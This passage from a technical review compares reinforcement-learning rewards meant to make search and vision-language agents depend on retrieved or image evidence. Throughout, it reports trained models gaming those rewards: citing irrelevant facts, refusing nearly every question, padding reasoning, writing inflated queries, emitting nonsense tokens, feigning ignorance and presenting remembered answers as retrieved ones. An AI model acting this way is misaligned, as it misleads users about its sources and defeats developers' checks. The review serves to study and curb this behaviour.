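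Without the third check, agents learned to game the score by finding things that fitted individual facts but had no connection to their answer, such as a different architect born in the right town. BrowseComp accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. Giving citation credit to wrong answers did more harm, lowering accuracy to 13.3%, below the 14.1% from before reinforcement learning. On questions this hard, a group may contain few or no right answers, so the update favours well-cited wrong ones. *MedAgent-R1* also gives credit to well-cited wrong answers, but its agent could already answer about 70% of the questions, so most groups would have contained right answers to learn from.

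The judge in *Chaining the Evidence* reads all the cited pages together rather than matching each claim to its own citation, so an answer could attach citations to the wrong sentences without being penalized. The 20-page cap limits how far an agent can exploit this, but the trained agent cited only 4.3 pages on average, so the cap probably rarely mattered. None of the three checks tests whether the reasoning depends on the cited evidence.

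*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule for agents that write research reports. It adds citation quality to the reward with a weight of 0.2, alongside separate terms for content, format and searching, so a report with poor citations keeps the rest of its reward. This probably leaves more unsupported claims in place than a gate would, judging by the difference the gate made for Chen's agent, although long reports are a different task.

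### Penalising irrelevant citations and rewarding refusals

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, penalise over-citing explicitly. A judge model scores how many of the facts needed for the answer appear in the cited documents (coverage) and how many of the citations are irrelevant (redundancy). The researchers express each score in standard deviations from the average of the group, and then combine them:

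advantage = 2 × outcome + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy

Suppose an agent has read 25 passages and needs two of them. If every attempt cites those two, their coverage scores are equal, so the penalty favours the attempt with the fewest irrelevant citations. The penalty is weaker when the agent can't tell which passages matter. Citing all 25 might then put its coverage one standard deviation above the group's average, which adds 3, while a redundancy score one standard deviation above average subtracts only 1. The study's main experiments vary the reward for refusing to answer but not this penalty, so they don't show how much over-citing the penalty prevents.

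They do show that an agent can avoid unsupported claims by making no claims at all. When an agent trained without worked examples received a fixed reward of just 0.05 for refusing, it refused 99.9% of the questions. The researchers addressed this by giving a smaller reward for refusing questions that the model could usually answer before this training, and by adjusting the reward as the refusal rate changed. The resulting agent refused 19% of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions that it answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. Chen and colleagues also discourage empty responses, by giving an empty evidence summary the same −0.5 reward as an unsupported one.

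### Scoring each step against its sources

If an agent writes nine supported claims and one invented one, the gate in *MedAgent-R1* causes the training update to make all ten less likely. Several studies therefore score the support for claims within the reasoning.

Zhou's team developed VERITAS, a method that scores a search agent on whether each search follows from the thought before it, whether each thought makes proper use of the results just retrieved, and whether the final answer follows from the last thought. Before training their own agent, they used these measures to compare existing ones. On questions from HotpotQA, Search-R1 made proper use of its search results only 56% of the time. On Natural Questions, one version of Search-R1 scored 69% and another scored 24%, although their answers were about equally accurate, so accuracy was a poor guide to how the agents used their evidence.

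Training with VERITAS improved the use of search results by around 14% and the match between thoughts and answers by around 7.7%, compared with a similar Search-R1 agent. Accuracy also rose. The measure of how thoughts use results comes closest to testing evidence dependence, since it is meant to catch an agent that ignores what it has retrieved. But it still checks only support, because a language model reads the results and the thought, and nobody changes the results to see whether the thought changes too.

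Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, score every sentence of a small model's reasoning about a supplied passage. If the final answer is right, each sentence gets +1 if the passage supports it and −1 if it doesn't. If the answer is wrong, all of the reasoning gets −1. They also cut an attempt off at its first unsupported sentence and have the model try again from there, so that it learns from two attempts that are identical up to that point.

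The policy soon learned to earn the +1 by writing sentences that were true but added nothing. In response, Nie and colleagues penalized supported sentences that closely repeat an earlier one. The first repeat earns 0.8 instead of 1, the next 0.6, and so on down to 0. This discourages repetition, but a policy could still earn the full +1 by copying a different irrelevant detail from the passage each time, because each sentence would be supported and none would be a repeat.

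For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of answers that a judge considered faithful to the passage rose from 66.2% to 79.8%, averaged over five question sets. The F1 score for accuracy, which measures word overlap with the known answer, rose from 44.9 to 62.3. Ordinary outcome training reached 77.3% on faithfulness but only 38.7 on F1. Scoring the sentences without restarting attempts at the mistake raised faithfulness only to 67.2%, so most of the gain depended on the restarts.

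As outcome training went on, the model's answers became more faithful to the passage while its reasoning became less so. To test whether unfaithful reasoning matters when the answer is right, Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the points that the model had got wrong in its reasoning. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of them. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers chose the hardest of five candidate questions each time, but it shows that an unsupported step can reflect a real misreading. Their main experiments show that the reasoning came to agree with the passage more often. Because those experiments always supply the passage containing the answer, they do not establish whether the model would have followed a different one.

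A support check can be too narrow for steps that apply a source to a particular case. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a child with leprosy who has four skin patches. A retrieved page states that the more severe form begins at six patches, and the agent concludes that the child has the milder form and needs two drugs rather than three. The page doesn't mention the child, so an entailment model that reads only the page might reject a sound step.

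*FaithMed* instead has a judge model answer yes-or-no questions about each step, drawn from a list of 15 that clinicians helped write. The questions cover five parts of medical reasoning: asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient, and reviewing the conclusion. The judge scores searches on whether they seek relevant evidence, and scores the steps that follow a search on how they appraise and apply the results. Training then compares each step with other steps taken in a similar situation.

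With process scores added for each step, a model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 47.8% accuracy on seven medical tests, compared with 41.0% after outcome training. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 61.2%, compared with 56.5%. When the process scores were for the whole attempt instead, the averages were only 41.5% and 56.8%. This is the clearest evidence among these studies for scoring steps separately. The researchers explain that otherwise an early search gets credit or blame for how the agent later reads the results.

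Scores for the reasoning itself also improved. The smaller model's score for appraising evidence rose from 23.5 to 44.9 out of 100, and its score for applying evidence rose from 20.6 to 38.8. These gains are less convincing than the gains in accuracy because the evaluation covers the same five parts of reasoning that the training rewarded. The researchers warn that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria without removing all its unsupported claims. Their main experiments don't test whether the reasoning depends on the cited evidence either.

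Med-PRM (Yun and colleagues, 2025) is a PRM for medical reasoning. According to *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its step-level supervision relies on static retrieval and verification against guidelines. Med-PRM gives each step a probability of being correct, and *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of errors in medical reasoning, counts a step as correct if that probability is at least 0.5. Checking against guidelines can catch a medically wrong step even when the policy cites nothing, but it doesn't test whether a step depends on the evidence it cites.

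## Training experiments that reward dependence on retrieved text

In *MedAgent-R1*, the agent's dependence on its search results rose as a side effect of a reward for citation support. Other teams include dependence itself in the reward. They remove, replace or hide retrieved text, recompute the probability of certain words, and turn the change into a reward. The methods differ most in which words they rescore: a cited sentence, a verdict on the search results, the agent's next thought, or the known right answer.

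### Choosing citations by deletion

Chuang and colleagues use deletion to choose citations for sentences that a model has already written. Their reward is the sum of the necessity and sufficiency scores. The probability given the full context appears in both with opposite signs, so it cancels:

reward = log p(sentence | cited text only) − log p(sentence | everything except the cited text)

Suppose the assistant writes that the library on Tarn Street opened in 1911. If that sentence has a probability of 0.88 given page 2 alone and 0.05 given all the other pages, citing page 2 earns a reward of 2.87. Citing page 3, which doesn't mention the opening, earns about −2.89, because the sentence is unlikely given page 3 alone and likely without it. When the model already knows the fact, the gap is much smaller but the order stays the same. For the year of the Moon landing, citing the page that gives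 it earns 0.05 and citing the page about gardening earns −0.05. The order is enough to choose a citation, because the candidates are all for the same sentence.

The team started with an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to cite individual sentences. For each statement in an answer, the model generated ten possible citations, and the team kept the one with the highest reward. The team then used SimPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses, to train the model to prefer these citations to its original ones.

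GPT-4o judged the results on five long-document tasks by checking whether the cited text supported each statement and whether all of it was relevant. Using the reward only to pick citations raised the combined score, citation F1, from 73.8 to 77.5. Training alone raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. On the HotpotQA task, picking citations by necessity alone raised the score from 64.1 to 66.6, compared with 67.0 for sufficiency alone and 68.8 for the sum of the two.

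Training also led the model to cite too much text, because the picked citations were slightly longer than the originals. The average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens, and F1 on HotpotQA fell to 60.5, below its starting point. Padding the shorter citations in the training pairs with random nearby sentences raised F1 to 71.5. But even with this padding, training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 produced citations averaging 195 tokens, and F1 fell back to 64.4.

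The deletion reward therefore improved citation support without human labels or a judge model during training. It did not make the answers depend more on the documents, because both responses in each training pair contain the same statements and differ only in their citations. A model that supplies a date from memory would still do so, but would cite a better page for it. Answer correctness barely changed, from 69.6 to 69.8.

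### Rewarding a change of verdict

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to make a search agent's reasoning depend on what it finds. They want to prevent what they call tool-call hacking, where an agent earns its reward with well-formed searches and right answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the search results. They also describe another symptom, where the agent calls the same tool repeatedly, whatever the question.

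Their method adds several checks to each attempt:

1. After each search, the system gives every returned snippet an ID.
2. The agent begins its next thought by stating whether the results were helpful, yes or no, and listing the IDs of the snippets it relies on.
3. A program gives the step +1 if the format is valid, the IDs exist, and the list is empty exactly when the verdict is "no". Otherwise the step gets −1.
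4. The program picks one step that passed, alters the search results, and recomputes the probability that the agent would write "yes".
5. GPT-4o-mini scores how well the cited snippets support the final answer.

Let q be the probability of "yes" with the real results and q′ the probability after the change. The alteration in step 4 depends on the agent's verdict:

- If the verdict was "yes", the program replaces the cited snippets with unrelated text, and the reward is q − q′.
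- If the verdict was "no", the program replaces one result with invented text that looks relevant, and the reward is q′ − q.

If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.10 when unrelated text replaces page 2, the agent gets a sensitivity score of 0.85. The full reward is the average of the citation score, the sensitivity score and an answer score. Early in training, the answer score mostly measures support from the cited snippets, and correctness gets more weight as the agent's accuracy rises.

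The researchers compared their new 7-billion-parameter agent with one that had the same tools but received rewards only for format and correct answers. Averaged over seven question sets, the new agent's accuracy was 67.4% and the comparison agent's was 60.2%, as judged by a language model. The gap in word overlap with the known answers was smaller, at 57.2 against 52.6. The new agent had also trained on worked examples written by GPT-5, which the comparison agent apparently had not. These examples can't explain the whole gain, because training on them alone gave an accuracy of only 41.9%.

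It is harder to tell how much the sensitivity score contributed, because Ma and colleagues show the effect of each reward as training curves, without final figures. Testing two steps per attempt instead of one made training steadier and improved final performance. Without the answer-support score, training became unstable and often collapsed, so that score may have contributed as much as the sensitivity score.

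### Reporting sensitivity without having it

An agent could earn the full sensitivity reward and still answer from memory, because the test recomputes only the word "yes". Suppose the agent already knows that the library opened in 1911. It reads page 2, marks it helpful, cites it, and writes the date it remembered. When unrelated text replaces page 2, the agent marks the results unhelpful. This shows that the agent can recognise a relevant page, but the program never checks whether the agent's reasoning or answer would also have changed.

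Changing 1911 to 1921 on page 2 would be a better test. The page would still be relevant, so the verdict should stay the same, and the sensitivity score would be about zero for both honest and dishonest agents. Only checking whether the agent writes a different date would distinguish them.

The reward may also encourage two bad habits. The first is citing every snippet. The program then replaces all the useful text, which makes the verdict more likely to change, and the citation score doesn't penalise the extra IDs. The second is judging plausible falsehoods to be helpful, which earns the agent reward because the invented text for a "no" verdict need not be true.

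Ma and colleagues define tool-call hacking partly as a failure of the reasoning or answer to change when someone meaningfully alters the search results, but they don't report how often this happens after training. In their one example, the word "content" replaced the whole search result. The comparison agent wrote that it had found the information, while the new agent marked the result unhelpful and decided to try another tool. They describe this contrast as consistent across questions. The improvement is useful because an agent that notices an empty result can keep searching, but the verdict reward trains exactly this skill.

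Their other evidence is that the new agent divided its calls more evenly among its tools, whereas the comparison agent sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool for opening pages. An agent can call several tools and ignore what they return, so this doesn't show dependence on retrieved text either.

### Hiding the results from the next turn

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, avoid the problem of self-reports by scoring the reasoning itself. Their method, CIPO, takes the thought and search query that follow a set of results and computes their likelihood twice:

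score = [log p(next turn | results visible) − log p(next turn | results hidden)] ÷ number of tokens in the turn

CIPO hides the results by blocking attention from the next turn's words to them. The results stay in the context, so its length and the position of every word are unchanged. This avoids some of the side effects of deleting a page, although a model never encounters such a block in normal use.

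The score can reward a passage that is useful only for the next search. In the earlier question about the party of Hawaii's sixth governor, the passage that names Linda Lingle doesn't contain the answer, but the turn scores well because the passage makes a query about her party much more likely.

Guo and colleagues trained agents with the outcome reward, the dependence score, or both. With help from GPT-5.5, they also judged how often each agent's reasoning relied on evidence that supported the right answer and how often it relied on irrelevant evidence. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter agents, with F1 averaged over seven question sets.

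| Reward | Answer F1 | Relied on supporting evidence (%) | Relied on irrelevant evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 37.2 | 21.9 | 11.3 |
| Dependence only | 43.0 | 48.5 | 28.9 |
| Both | 50.4 | 60.7 | 9.1 |

Rewarding only dependence on retrieved text more than doubled the agent's reliance on irrelevant evidence. Adding the outcome reward reduced this reliance, presumably because irrelevant evidence rarely leads to correct answers.

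The gain in F1 is probably smaller than it appears in the table. In another comparison, the same model trained with ordinary GRPO reached an F1 of 42.9. Training with the combined reward raised F1 by 7.5 points over that result, and training with the dependence score alone raised it hardly at all.

Guo and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label whole attempts as driven by evidence or by prior knowledge. It labeled 41.9% of attempts as evidence-driven for CIPO and 29.9% for IGPO, an earlier method that rewards each turn for making the right answer more likely. But GPT-5.5 only read the attempts, so it could catch an agent that stated a guess before searching, but not one that took the answer from memory and presented it as something it had just found. Reasoning that refers to the search results more often would also look more evidence-driven. Hiding or changing the evidence after training would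 have been a stronger test.

### Scoring a whole answer

*CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the removal test to the model's whole response to a question. The model receives up to 30 documents, some marked in advance as supporting the answer. The method removes each supporting document in turn and bases the reward on the largest resulting fall in the response's log-likelihood.

In their analysis, specific facts from the documents score highly, but so do document numbers such as "2" and "3", because a reference to document 2 is unlikely when that document is missing, whether or not the model used its content. Longer responses can also score higher by repeating the source. The researchers therefore divide the score by the square root of the response's length and ignore scores below a threshold.

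They also expected some answers to be "faithfully wrong", meaning that the model accurately repeats a false document. To prevent this, they rescale the dependence scores within each group of attempts to run from 0 to 1, then multiply each by 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer therefore gets 0, but so does a right answer with the lowest dependence score in its group. When the model can answer a question from memory, this could penalise a good response for using fewer details from the document.

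Models trained with the dependence score did more than three points better than their counterparts on PRGB, a benchmark that uses placeholders to prevent models from relying on memory. The gain is therefore better evidence of dependence on retrieved text than a judge's reading.

### Measuring what a search adds to the right answer

A developer who knows the right answer can instead reward each search for making that answer more likely. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, compare the real search results with three sets of random documents taken from other questions:

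score = log p(right answer | real results) − average log p(right answer | random documents)

The log-probabilities are averages per token. The comparison also swaps the short summary that the agent writes after each search. In one example, the agent must name the father of the founder of experimental psychology. The log-probability of "Maximilian Wundt" is −1.82 with the real results and −3.54 with random ones, so the search scores the difference, 1.72.

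This score measures whether the search was useful, not whether the agent used what it found. If an agent found the right page but ignored it and answered from memory, the query would still get its full score. But the score is harder to inflate, because it measures the probability of text that the agent doesn't write. Copying odd details from a page doesn't raise the score unless they make the right answer more likely.

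The score can still penalize a sensible search when the model already knows the answer. When the question was when the Eiffel Tower was completed, the search results correctly gave 1889 but also mentioned 1887. The model's average per-token probability for the correct year was about 0.66 with these results and 0.84 with random documents, so the search got a negative score. Liang and colleagues set scores between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, which removes most such cases. Without this rule, average accuracy over seven question sets fell from 43.0% to 41.6%.

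They also found two ways in which the policy exploited the reward:

- The reward goes to the words of the search query. When every word received the full score, the policy wrote needlessly long queries to collect more of it, and accuracy fell to 40.8%. Dividing the score by the length of the query fixed this.
- When negative scores counted in full, the policy avoided them by searching less. It went from about 1.85 searches per question towards one, and accuracy fell to 39.1%, below the 40.3% it reached with no search score at all. The final method counts only a tenth of each negative score.

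Rewarding only the query also discourages the agent from hiding what it already knows. If the agent writes "the capital of France is Paris" before searching, the answer becomes likely even with random documents, which lowers the search's score. Leaving out the guess would raise the score, but training applies that score only to the query and not to the agent's thought, so the agent has little incentive to hide the guess.

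The search score raised accuracy by 2.7 points in total. It may help most when every attempt at a question fails, because it can still rate a query that found the right page higher than one that didn't. At the start of training, every attempt failed on about 58% of the questions.

### Deleting a whole turn

*LOTAPO* (Zhu, Wu and Wang, 2026) also measures the likelihood of the right answer, but only after the agent has finished searching. It then replaces one entire turn, including the thought, the query and the results, with the marker "[DELETE]" and leaves the other turns unchanged. If the right answer becomes less likely, the deleted turn earns a positive score.

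Assigning credit at the end makes it possible to reward evidence that becomes useful only alongside later evidence. For example, if one page names a library's architect and a later page gives the architect's birthplace, the first page might add little until the agent has read both.

However, this method can miss a page whose main use was to suggest the next search. In the Hawaii example, deleting the turn that found Lingle's name leaves in place the later search for her party and its results. If the later turn repeats that Lingle was the sixth governor, deleting the earlier turn may barely change the likelihood of the right answer. The *Bridge Evidence* study avoided this by running the search again after each deletion. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) studies such comparisons when a developer observes only some of the outcomes.

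LOTAPO averaged 32.6% accuracy on seven question sets, against 26.3% for the best agent trained only on outcomes and 27.3% for IGPO. Replacing IGPO's comparison with deletion raised accuracy to 28.5%. Discarding scores whose sign had flipped during normalisation added the other 4.1 percentage points.

The sign flips because training compares each turn's score with the group's average. If three turns have raw scores of −0.1, −0.5 and −0.6, their average is −0.4, so the first turn gets a positive score even though deleting it made the right answer more likely. LOTAPO sets such scores to zero. The same rule raised IGPO's accuracy by only 0.9 points, so it seems to work best when combined with deletion.

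Zhu and colleagues caution that their score depends on the context and the policy, and is not a formally identified causal effect. The score also tests one turn at a time, so it can miss evidence that is duplicated across turns.

The table compares the methods that score citations, reasoning and searches.

| Method | What changes | What the score measures | Does the score need the right answer? | Gain over outcome reward |
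|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCite, Chuang and colleagues | Cited sentences removed, or kept alone | Likelihood of the written statement | No | Not compared; citation F1 rose 4.1 points after training |
| Proof-of-Use, Ma and colleagues | Unrelated text replaces cited snippets, or a lure replaces one result | Probability of the verdict "helpful" | No | 7.2 points of judged accuracy, for the whole method |
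| CIPO, Guo and colleagues | Latest results hidden | Likelihood of the next thought and query | No | 7.5 points of F1 |
| IG-Search, Liang and colleagues | Random documents replace the results | Likelihood of the right answer | Yes | 2.7 points of accuracy |
| LOTAPO, Zhu and colleagues | A marker replaces the whole turn | Likelihood of the right answer | Yes | 6.3 points of accuracy |

The studies used different models, questions and measures, so their gains can't be used to rank the methods. For example, the baseline for IG-Search was already rewarded for including the right answer in its summaries, which left less to gain. Proof-of-Use and CIPO also need known answers for the outcome part of their rewards, though not for the dependence score.

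### What to put in the evidence's place

Liang and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with four different replacements for the search results.

| Replacement | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random documents and their summary | 43.0 |
| Random documents, with the agent's own summary kept | 42.8 |
| The lowest-ranked results for the same query | 41.4 |
| Nothing | 40.3 |

Scoring searches by comparing the real results with an empty context gave the same accuracy as using no search score. The researchers explain that an empty context is also much shorter, so the score partly measures the effect of length. The loss was greatest on questions that need several searches, where this error can build up. Comparing with the lowest-ranked results instead can understate what the real results added, because the lowest-ranked results often concern the same subject and may also make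 the right answer more likely.

The main method's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across three training runs. The difference between the two versions with random documents is therefore negligible, but the 2.7-point gap between random documents and no documents is probably real.

Guo and colleagues found an even larger effect when they changed which text they hid from a 3-billion-parameter agent. All versions kept the outcome reward.

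| Text hidden to compute the score | Answer F1 |
|---|---|
| All of the latest results | 45.6 |
| Only evidence that supports the answer | 44.8 |
| A random part of the context, of equal size | 38.2 |
| Only evidence that doesn't support the answer | 34.5 |

Hiding random text is a useful control because it shows that the gain doesn't come from just any disturbance to the context. Hiding only the unhelpful evidence rewards the agent for depending on it, and reliance on irrelevant evidence rose to 45.3%, compared with 10.6% for the standard method. When Guo and colleagues scored everything the agent wrote after the results, instead of just the next turn, F1 fell to 34.2.

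Random documents may not always be the best replacement. LOTAPO leaves only a marker in place of the deleted turn, yet its scores still helped, possibly because it also removes the query. An empty result in IG-Search leaves a query with no reply, which the model would rarely have seen. No study has compared the two approaches on the same agent.

The replacement text in a test of dependence should also be hard to recognise. An agent can spot the unrelated text in Proof-of-Use from a few words, but it would have to read more closely to spot a page about the same library that omits the opening date.

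### Tests of dependence after training

The studies of IG-Search and LOTAPO measured answer accuracy and some features of the searches, so they can't show whether the agents reported their sources more faithfully. Chuang and colleagues measured citation support. Ma and colleagues relied on tool use and an example, while Guo and colleagues relied on a judge's reading. Tan and colleagues used a benchmark designed to separate use of the documents from use of memory.

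Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, went further by changing a fact in the retrieved text after training and checking whether the agent kept its original answer. Their reward also deals with facts that the model already knows. It credits dependence only when the agent needed to search:

- right answer after searching: 1 + a × dependence × need, minus a penalty for more than one search
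- right answer without searching: 1 + b × (1 − need)

Here a and b are fixed weights, dependence is the estimated chance that deleting the results would change the answer, and need is the estimated chance that the agent could not have answered without searching. For the library's opening date, dependence and need are both 0.95, so the dependence bonus is 0.90 × a. For the Moon landing, both are 0.10, so the bonus is only 0.01 × a, while answering directly earns 0.90 × b. Every right answer still earns more than any wrong one. Need is the same for every attempt at a question, so the agent can't raise it in one attempt by acting as if it couldn't answer without searching.

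To avoid running these tests on every attempt, Cheng and colleagues train two small predictors that use the policy's internal values as input. They run the real interventions on a separate set of 300 questions and use the results to retrain the predictors every 25 updates. By the 150th update of the 3-billion-parameter agent, predictors that were not retrained had fallen close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.59 for dependence and 0.48 for need, compared with 0.88 and 0.79 for the retrained predictors.

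The table shows results for 3-billion-parameter agents on Natural Questions. The third column covers only questions where the agent had originally run a search and answered correctly.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Kept its answer after the fact changed (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to search | 25.0 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Mainly right answers (Search-R1) | 35.2 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
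| A process reward model (AgentPRM) | 38.0 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 judging support | 40.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Dependence when needed (Search-G1) | 45.3 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

Search-G1 depended most on its evidence by this measure, but the agent trained mainly for correct answers already followed the changed text about 95% of the time, which left little room for improvement. A clear false statement on the page is probably easy to follow, especially for a small model that can answer only 14% of these questions from memory.

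Agents can look less dependent on retrieved text when evidence is missing than when it is false. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model declined to answer 47% of questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. After Search-R1 training, it declined only 3–14%. An agent can therefore follow a page that contradicts its memory and still answer when it has found nothing. In *MedAgent-R1*, the agent trained on outcomes similarly stayed fairly accurate when its search results were irrelevant. A developer who tests only with altered facts would not see that an agent answers without evidence.

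Removing the dependence bonus from Search-G1 lowered accuracy only slightly, from 36.8% to 35.4% on another question set, 2WikiMultiHopQA. But it lowered a broader score from 0.97 to 0.80. That score measures whether the agent responds properly to changed evidence and whether answers given without searching stay correct. This suggests that the bonus changes how the agent uses evidence, and that accuracy alone would hardly show the change.

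The comparison with the GPT-5 judge is the most relevant to whether a causal check is worth adding to a support check. The judge scored each finished attempt on how well the evidence supported it, without changing anything. The agent trained on those scores kept its original answer in 3.8% of cases, only slightly more than the 3.4% for Search-G1. People then checked the answers to 600 questions that both agents had attempted. Search-G1 gave a correct and supported answer to 36.0% of them, and the judge-trained agent to 35.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. For short factual questions answered from Wikipedia, rewarding dependence therefore produced no measurable gain in supported answers over rewarding support. Search-G1 did make about a third fewer searches, and it needed no judge during reinforcement learning.

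## Training experiments that reward dependence on image evidence

When a tester deletes a retrieved page, the same fact is often still available from another page or from the model's training. Images avoid much of this problem. The tester can hide part of a picture without changing the question's wording, and a model can't have learned how many people are in a photograph that wasn't in its training data. Hiding a region also leaves the picture the same size, so it doesn't shorten the input or renumber anything.

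*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used this separation to test eight vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text. The share of the reasoning's visual claims that the visuals supported fell by 18.2% when the visuals were changed and by 3.1% when the question was reworded, although accuracy fell by about 8% in both cases. The larger fall is hard to interpret, because that share would not have fallen for a model that described the altered scene correctly.

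The separation is limited because some questions repeat what the picture shows, such as the length of a triangle's side, and others have answers that a model can guess, such as the number of wheels on a car.

### Comparing the full image with a masked one

In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first read 200 wrong answers from a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and outcome rewards. The model had misread the picture in 67% of them, for example by attaching the label x to the wrong side of a figure.

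Their method, PAPO, gives the policy a reason to use the picture. After the policy writes a response, PAPO recomputes the response's probability with a copy of the image in which about 60% of the small square patches, chosen at random, are black. It then adds a term to the training objective:

- ratio = p(response | full image) ÷ p(response | masked image)
- term = ratio − log(ratio) − 1

The term is 0 when the ratio is 1, 0.31 when it is 2, and 14.1 when it is 18. It has a small weight, usually 0.01 or 0.02, and applies to every response, right or wrong. It is part of the objective rather than the reward, and this arrangement is the most open to feigned ignorance.

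Wang and colleagues report average relative gains of 4.4% to 17.5%. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over nine question sets. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, drops the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

| Model and training | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 |
| 7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| 3B, GRPO with no drift penalty | 50.2 | 53.2 |
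| 7B, GRPO with no drift penalty | 61.3 | 61.5 |
| 3B, DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 |
| 7B, DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 |
| 7B, DAPO with a stabilising term | 62.3 | 63.2 |

The 17.5% comes from the 7B DAPO comparison, in which the run without PAPO collapsed late in training. Stabilising that run reduces PAPO's lead to 0.9 points. In the 7B GRPO comparison, about three-fifths of the gain comes from a single counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. PAPO clearly helped the smaller model, but the evidence for a broad benefit at 7B is weak.

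The researchers also followed up on 60 questions that the GRPO model got wrong by misreading the picture. With PAPO, 41% of the answers became correct, 24% were still misreadings, and 25% had other mistakes.

### How the policy inflated the difference

With a weight of 0.02 and no safeguard, the 7B policy learned to increase the term without relying more on the image. Its responses could begin sensibly but then filled with irrelevant text, numbers and apparently meaningless strings. A language-model judge rated the relevance of responses to geometry questions about 18% lower for the collapsed model than for the ordinary GRPO model. The measured difference between the two images also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token.

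A hypothetical example shows why the term rewards nonsense. In a sensible sentence, the preceding words already make most tokens likely. If "triangle" has a probability of 0.95 with the full image and 0.90 with the masked one, it adds only about 0.0015 to the term. An arbitrary token has no such support from its context. If its probability is 0.02 with the full image and 0.0005 with the masked one, the ratio is 40 and the token adds about 35, so a few such tokens outweigh a page of careful description.

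As the collapse began, the perception loss fell sharply, which presumably means that the measured difference grew, since training maximises it. The reward for right answers also fell, and more tokens reached the limit on how far one update may change their probability. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its predictions, rose with both the full and the masked image. The rise with the masked image fits feigned ignorance, but the rise with the full image suggests that the model had not simply learned to hide what it knew.

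Wang and colleagues tried four remedies on this run:

- A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the collapse, and average accuracy reached 60.4%.
- An entropy penalty with the full image only also prevented it, with 61.1%.
- An entropy penalty with the masked image only delayed the collapse.
- A penalty on both entropies, which they call Double Entropy Loss, prevented it and gave the best accuracy, 61.7%.

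The double penalty discourages unpredictable text but doesn't remove the incentive to inflate the difference, which can overwhelm the penalty if it is strong enough. When the researchers raised the weight of the perception term to 0.04, the 3B model collapsed even with the penalty, and its average accuracy fell to 34.4%. Larger models collapsed at lower weights. Blacking out the entire image also made the collapse happen sooner.

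Accuracy did not reliably reveal this failure. With a weak entropy penalty, the 7B model collapsed late in training but still averaged 59.4%, slightly above ordinary GRPO. It also scored higher on the counting test than any of the stable versions with that penalty.

### Hiding what the model looks at

A random mask hides background and evidence alike. *CFPO* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's attention to choose what to hide. It selects the parts of the image where attention from the question's words is more than two standard deviations above the average. In the attention layers, it replaces the information from those parts with the average over the whole image. Training then maximises the same kind of difference as in PAPO.

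Across ten benchmarks with a 3B model, the average relative gains were 3.17% over GRPO and 6.25% over DAPO. The gains over PAPO were smaller, at 1.32% and 2.13%, or 0.7 and 1.25 percentage points. The advantage held with a 7B model, which scored 63.4% against 62.3%.

The choice of replacement again affected accuracy, which was 55.3% with the image average, 55.0% with random noise, and 53.9% with an average of the text tokens, the same as GRPO alone. The term also remained unstable. With DAPO, a weight of 0.02 made accuracy drop late in training as entropy rose, so Yu and colleagues halved the weight and added an entropy term.

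The CFPO paper overstates its method by describing it as a guarantee that the reasoning rests on valid evidence. CFPO hides whatever the model attends to, whether or not it is relevant to the question. In one of the paper's successful examples, the question asks for the word below a large "HW7" on an athlete's clothing, and the older models read out the wrong text. If a policy focuses on "HW7", CFPO hides "HW7" and rewards the policy for depending on it. Only the outcome reward discourages this. In another successful example, about a half-eaten pizza, the trained model gives the right number of slices, but its explanation says that all the slices have been taken out and that one remains in each half.

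### Testing the region that matters

*Evidence-RL* (2026) is motivated by this weakness. It argues that a model can give the same answer based on the evidence that settles the question, irrelevant parts of the image, or what it expects in general. Blacking out most of an image removes the first two together and adds disturbances of its own, so the result can't show which one the model relied on.

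The method therefore hides one object that probably contains the evidence and, separately, three other regions of equal size. The object's location comes from existing labels that nobody wrote with the question in mind. For each region, the researchers measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls, and compute:

margin = tanh[(fall for the evidence region − average fall for the others) ÷ standard deviation of the others]

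The function tanh squeezes the result between −1 and 1. The margin then controls how much credit a right answer receives:

reward = answer score × ½[1 + tanh(margin ÷ 0.2)] + 0.1 × margin

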